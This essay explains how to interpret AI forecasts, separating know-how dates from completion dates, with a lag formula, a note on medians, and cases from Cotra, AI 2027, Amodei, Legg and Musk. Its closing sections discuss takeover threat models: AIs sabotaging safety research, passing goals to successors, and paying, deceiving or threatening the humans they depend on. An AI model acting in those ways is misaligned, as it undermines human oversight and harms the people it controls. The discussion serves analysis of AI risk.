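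The best reply to Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan is that much of this friction exists because AI does only part of each job. Review became a bottleneck at Chen and Stratton's firms because AI wrote the code and people had to check it. If AI could review code as reliably as a senior engineer, the bottleneck would disappear. Firms would also need to reorganise less for an AI that could do a whole job, because they could employ it much like a remote worker and it could help to install itself, as Alexander suggests. If established firms refused to adopt it, new ones could start without their habits. Epoch AI's charts are a small example of how quickly people can hand over a task once AI can do all of it.

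Driverless taxis are probably the best test of this reply so far, because Waymo's software already does the driver's whole job. Some of the friction did disappear. Passengers needed no training, and no taxi company had to change how it worked, because Waymo set up its own service. But Waymo still had to buy cars, build depots and persuade regulators. AI that could also build the cars and depots would remove more of the delay, though the cars would still need permission to use the roads.

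The reply is therefore most convincing for work that stays inside the computer, but even there, someone has to know that the AI is good enough before letting it work unsupervised. The developers in METR's study misjudged whether AI was helping them, even after many hours of using it. A firm that wanted AI to approve its own code would need better evidence than developers' impressions, and for mistakes that appear only after months of use, collecting it would take months.

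## How should an aggressive AI prediction be read?

At a conference in New York, a moderator asked ten panellists whether AI that could do everything humans can do was more likely than not to exist by 2030. Seven or eight raised their hands. A few questions later, eight of the ten said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR who was on the panel, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the combination puzzled her. When she asked about it, some of the others backed away from the moderator's definition and said that in a sense AGI had already arrived.

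The moderator had defined AGI, but the panellists seem to have answered with their own idea of it in mind. The question about jobs revealed this because they had to say what they thought would happen. Readers can check a surprising prediction in the same way, by looking at what else the forecaster expects.

### Four things to look for

The forecaster's own words usually contain most of the information a reader needs, though often not in the sentence that people quote.

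1. Which of the five stages does the date belong to? Verbs are the best clue. "Could" and "invent" usually point to know-how, "launch" points to completion, and "develop" can mean either.
2. How long does the forecaster allow for the task, and with what equipment?
3. What does the prediction depend on? "Two years after AI automates research" is a duration, and it becomes a date only when somebody also dates the automation.
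4. What could happen, and by when, that would count against the prediction? If the answer lies centuries away, the reader needs an earlier sign that the forecaster would accept.

Small changes in a definition matter most when the event seems close. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra edits, says that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median wait. It gives three thresholds for automating a field such as AI research. AIs are "adequate" when they could make at least some progress without people, which farm machines still can't do in farming. They reach "parity" when losing the AIs would slow the work more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. Cotra thinks AIs could become adequate at AI research within a couple of years or may be already, with parity perhaps two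 years later and supremacy within another year. One person's forecast could therefore give dates several years apart for "AI automates AI research", depending on the definition.

### From a know-how date to a completion date

If the forecast concerns know-how, a reader who wants a date for the finished project has to add the execution lag. Let K be the year in which know-how arrives and L the lag in years. The chance that the project is complete by year T is

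P(complete by T) = Σ P(K = t) × P(L ≤ T − t)

The sum covers every year t up to T. For each year, it multiplies the chance that the know-how arrives that year by the chance that the time left until T is enough.

Suppose a forecaster gives know-how a 4% chance of arriving in each year from 2031 to 2040, for a total of 40%, then a 2% chance in each year from 2041 to 2060, and a 20% chance of arriving later or never. The 40% is Christiano's number, but his forecast probably included some of the industry as well, so this is only an illustration. The table combines these probabilities with three different lags, each with three equally likely lengths.

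| Complete by | Short lag (1, 2 or 3 years) | Medium lag (5, 10 or 15 years) | Long lag (20, 40 or 60 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 32% | 7% | 0% |
| 2050 | 56% | 37% | 0% |
| 2060 | 76% | 60% | 13% |

The 7% is for a medium lag, which is at least five years, so the know-how has to arrive by 2035 for the project to be finished by 2040. Each year from 2031 to 2035 contributes 4% × 1/3, because only the shortest of the three lags is certain to fit, and the five years add up to about 7%. Three people could therefore agree completely about when AI will have the know-how and still give 32%, 7% and 0% for a finished project by 2040.

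The figures in all three columns are conditional on somebody eventually finishing. A forecaster who thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody ever will should multiply every figure by 0.3, which turns the 60% into 18%.

The formula also uses the same lag no matter when know-how arrives. That may be wrong, since an AI in 2050 would probably have more robots to work with than an AI in 2031, which would shorten the lag in later cases. But if AI is easy to improve, know-how could come early and much better AI engineers could follow soon after, which would shorten the lag in early cases. A careful forecaster can use a different lag distribution for each year in which know-how might arrive.

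### Why medians don't add

Adding the median execution lag to the median date for know-how can give the wrong median date for the whole project. Suppose know-how has a 60% chance of taking one year and otherwise takes twenty, and the execution lag independently has the same odds. Each median is one year, so adding them gives two years. But the project takes two years only if both steps are quick, and the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. There is a further 48% chance that one step is quick and the other slow, which takes 21 years, so the true median is 21 years.

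Adding medians can also overestimate the total time. If each of the two steps has a 40% chance of taking one year and otherwise takes twenty, the medians add up to forty years, but the true median is 21. Averages do add correctly, but they don't help here because any chance that the project never finishes makes the average wait infinite.

Subtracting one forecast's median from another's can mislead in a similar way. *I updated my timelines* gives a median of 12 years until machines start to use up the Sun, and a 10% chance that they start within three. Seven months later, the same writer gave a median of 3.3 years for "dyson sphere level capability". The median dates are about eight years apart, but that gap isn't the writer's estimate of the execution lag. The second forecast assumes no coordinated slowdown, an assumption the first doesn't state, and the writer had become more optimistic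 about AI in between, after an OpenAI model won a major programming contest.

### Cotra's spacecraft

In the passage that Epoch AI quotes, Cotra gives near-light-speed spacecraft and molecular nanotechnology as examples of what "a vast population of superhuman AI agents" will likely develop within a year or two. This is most likely a prediction about know-how rather than finished products. In another essay, Planned Obsolescence proposes measuring the speed of AI progress by how many years of advances in physical technology, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year. This measure includes discoveries and better processes, so a spacecraft design with working versions of its difficult parts would count. Launching a ship is a further step, and getting a one-tonne craft to 90% of the speed of light would take at least 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules, nearly a fifth of the energy humanity uses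 in a year.

The year or two also begins only once the superhuman agents exist. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI better than any human expert at everything that can be done remotely would probably arrive in the early 2030s, so the prediction doesn't put the technology in the 2020s. Because the spacecraft is only an example, an AI civilisation with nanotechnology but no fast ships would still fit the prediction. Two years of work by a population of superhuman agents that advanced technology by only five or ten years' worth would count against it.

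### The satellites in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* opens with a prediction and a claim about what is possible. Kokotajlo and colleagues predict that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution, and consider it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of this decade.

In the scenario's ending where the companies keep racing, machines have by 2035 launched trillions of tonnes of planetary material and turned it into rings of satellites around the Sun. These satellites have actually been built, but they are far from a complete Dyson swarm. Five trillion tonnes would be about three parts in a hundred million of the swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's model. Even that much would supply nearly 200,000 times the power people use now, if the collectors were as good as the model's.

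The 2035 satellites are best read as an illustration of what could follow from a very fast start. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland said the writers wanted the story to be as plausible as a story that detailed could be. They tried to get the important points right and accepted that many particulars were individually unlikely. For example, he recalled giving the AIs' specific goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The writers also had a separate forecast of how fast AI would improve, but they finished it fairly late, when changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work, so they made few changes.

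Nobody could check the later predictions in that ending, because the AIs have killed almost everyone by 2030. The early parts are easier to check. According to Lifland, the scenario has AI speeding up progress in AI software by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026 and coming close to fully automating coding in early 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old pace, is consistent with the 1.5 figure but too wide to confirm it.

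By April 2026, Kokotajlo had revised his median date for an Automated Coder to mid-2028, more than a year later than in the story. Delaying every later event by the same amount would put the satellites in about 2036, but this assumes that the time from coding to satellites hasn't changed. The new coding date provides no evidence about whether it has.

### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work by itself for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, and he calls these copies a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The AI has no body but can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He wrote that it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer.

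The essay is unusually clear about the difference between having the geniuses and getting results from them. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. Experiments can go only as fast as the cells, animals and machines they depend on. Some fields lack data, as particle physics does without new accelerators. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. People have laws and habits, and may refuse to cooperate. Nobody can break the laws of physics. He expects AI to run into these limits often at first, and eventually to find ways around some of them.

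With those limits in mind, he predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. That tenfold speed-up would start when the geniuses arrive, so even if they arrived in 2026, the results would come in the 2030s.

"As early as 2026" is hard to refute because it is only an earliest date. Anthropic was more definite in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. If the best models still fail Epoch AI's tests of ordinary office work in the spring of 2027, that will be good evidence against the narrower date, but not against the tenfold speed-up, which could still follow if the systems arrive later.

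### Legg's 65%

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes three levels of AI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds can, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Superintelligence, the third level, comes after full AGI.

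In November 2026, Digg reported that he now put minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. This forecast is about AI with the know-how of an ordinary person, excluding physical work. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, his earlier estimate of the gap between minimal and full AGI would put full AGI between 2030 and 2033. The 65% doesn't apply to full AGI, because he gave no probability for the gap.

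Under this definition, a single typical mental task that most people can do and no AI can is enough to show that minimal AGI hasn't arrived. But if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that will be fairly weak evidence against Legg, who gave that outcome a 35% chance. A sceptic who gives minimal AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by then puts about 2.6 times as much probability as Legg on its failing to arrive, while Legg puts 6.5 times as much as the sceptic on its arriving.

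### Musk's satellites

In January 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. In its application, SpaceX described this as a first step towards a civilisation that could use the Sun's full power. When SpaceX took over Musk's AI company xAI in February, he estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. He calculated that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of computing capacity annually.

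That would be a huge project, since the world's rockets lift only a few thousand tonnes a year, but it would still be tiny compared with a Dyson swarm. After ten years at that rate, the satellites would use about a terawatt, or one part in 380 trillion of the Sun's output. Reaching the full output would take about 48 more doublings. Someone who heard "a step towards using the Sun's full power" and concluded that Musk had predicted a Dyson sphere would be mistaken, because the phrase doesn't say when that goal would be reached.

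The claim about cost is a real prediction, and buyers will be able to check it by February 2029 by comparing what the same amount of computing costs in orbit and on the ground. Unlike Cotra or Legg, Musk controls much of the equipment and can decide to start. His prediction is therefore partly a plan, which is a reason to take the launches seriously. But he has investors and regulators to persuade, so there is reason to doubt the schedule.

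### "That sounds absurd"

Many people stop listening when a forecaster mentions a Dyson sphere. Christiano thought there would most likely be no Dyson sphere even in 2040, so those who treat the absence of one in December 2026 as a refutation are mistaken. Even in 2040, its absence would be weak evidence against a forecast about knowing how to build one, because it is possible that nobody will have tried.

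Forecasters choose extreme examples partly because mild words hide disagreement. According to Planned Obsolescence, it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without naming things it could do in the physical world. Cotra complains that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" lose readers' attention and mean very different things to different people. A strange example shows that a claim is extreme and so needs strong evidence, but the example would seem strange whether or not the claim was true.

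Recent forecasts also tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the following 18 months. Experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) all expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were furthest off. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. Todd's comparison covers only what AI can do, so it gives no reason to trust the same leaders' predictions about factories or spacecraft.

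*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* contains a good example of how to be sceptical of an aggressive prediction. In it, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI and its machines could survive and grow without any people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He argues that a robot that needs repairs every week isn't economical however clever its software is, and that people in chip factories know many things nobody has written down. He also names evidence that would change his mind, such as a rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots.

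Cotra has noticed that each side has a ready explanation for the other's mistakes. Those who expect slow change point out that people could have made the same argument for fast change about television or computers. Those who expect fast change reply that their critics always assume some bottleneck, but never name one that would hold growth down to 2% a year. People on either side can use these replies to avoid looking at the details.

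### "So everything will be different by then"

It is a mistake to treat the date when AI becomes able to do something as the date when ordinary life changes. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI improves around the time of AGI, from "impact takeoff", how quickly AI's effects grow. Its best guess is that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year unless people chose to go slower, but that is an estimate of capabilities takeoff, not impact takeoff.

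Even Kokotajlo, who expects both superintelligence and mass robot production to come quickly, expects superintelligence to come first. He told 80,000 Hours that when AIs become superintelligent inside the companies, most people will still be doing their jobs much as they do today. The companies would then have to build robots, probably by buying or converting car factories and hiring large numbers of workers for the AIs to direct. His team guessed that superintelligence could do this about five times as fast as governments converted their economies in the Second World War. He said ordinary obstacles such as lobbying and regulation would slow this down "enormously", which is why he expects it to take "a whole year".

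Lee expects this step to take much longer, with 10 to 20 years between the first robot with all the abilities of a person and hundreds of millions of affordable ones. Six years before the debate, he tried a small delivery robot at a university and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The robot's company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though he knows of no major hardware breakthrough they needed.

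A student who read Legg's 65% and gave up on a medical degree would therefore be making a mistake even if Legg is right. A year in which nothing seems to change is also poor evidence that the capability isn't real. Cotra thinks many people call the models they already use AGI, see that the world looks much the same, and decide that AGI doesn't matter very much.

This confusion also affects policy, because much of the disagreement about whether to speed AI up or slow it down is about the execution lag. In Cotra's experience, people who want to speed AI up tend to expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to perhaps 35. People who fear a catastrophe tend to expect an upheaval within a few years or even weeks, and would like it to take ten years.

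### When the know-how date matters more

The completion date is what matters to someone planning power stations, but the know-how date can matter more for questions about who controls AI, because people may have to make the decisive choices before anyone builds anything unusual.

In *AI 2027*, as Lifland describes it on AXRP, a committee of officials and company leaders sees signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research and votes on whether to slow down. If they continue, the AIs design their own successors and pass on their goals. The vote takes place during the explosion in AI abilities, before industry takes off in 2028, so a government that waited for robot factories to appear would miss it.

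The people in charge may also understand less by then. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about automating AI research, concludes that human oversight "would likely decline" as AI did more of the research, and that faster progress would make it harder to notice problems and intervene (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 443*). Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade, and that some preparations can't wait until then. At that rate, an institution that normally takes five years to write a rule would face fifty years of technological change while writing it.

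Know-how is also much easier to copy than physical means. Inspectors can visit a mine on Earth and a government can shut it down, but a thief who copies a trained model can keep it for good. Kokotajlo said that security experts inside and outside the AI companies think Chinese intelligence could probably steal what it wanted if it tried hard enough.

The strongest objection is that power also requires physical means. A brilliant AI in a data centre depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, and those people could turn it off. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of workers to keep today's AI running. She accepts that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before they could kill everyone without destroying themselves. On this view, the date to watch is when AI gets the factories and robots, which Lee estimates is probably decades away.

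This is convincing about extinction, but much less so about losing control. Taking power requires far less equipment than building a swarm, and people already have much of that equipment. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no smarter than people could still come to outnumber them and control more resources. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly hold power securely while people still did important physical work for them. The AIs could pay, deceive or threaten those people.

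Lee thinks AI could run a society of people who wore cameras and followed instructions through earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He and Cotra disagree mainly about how many people this would take. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because people would have to be on site when machines got stuck, for example at a mine in Chile. If he is right, the AI would need the cooperation of about as many people as work in a large European country, and a widespread strike could stop it. If a few thousand were enough, it might not need such broad cooperation.

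The objection is therefore a reason to track how many people AI still depends on, as well as what it can do. Cotra, who discussed how to do this with Lee, would like someone to go through the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories and power stations, count the people whose work the AIs couldn't do without, and repeat the count as automation spreads.
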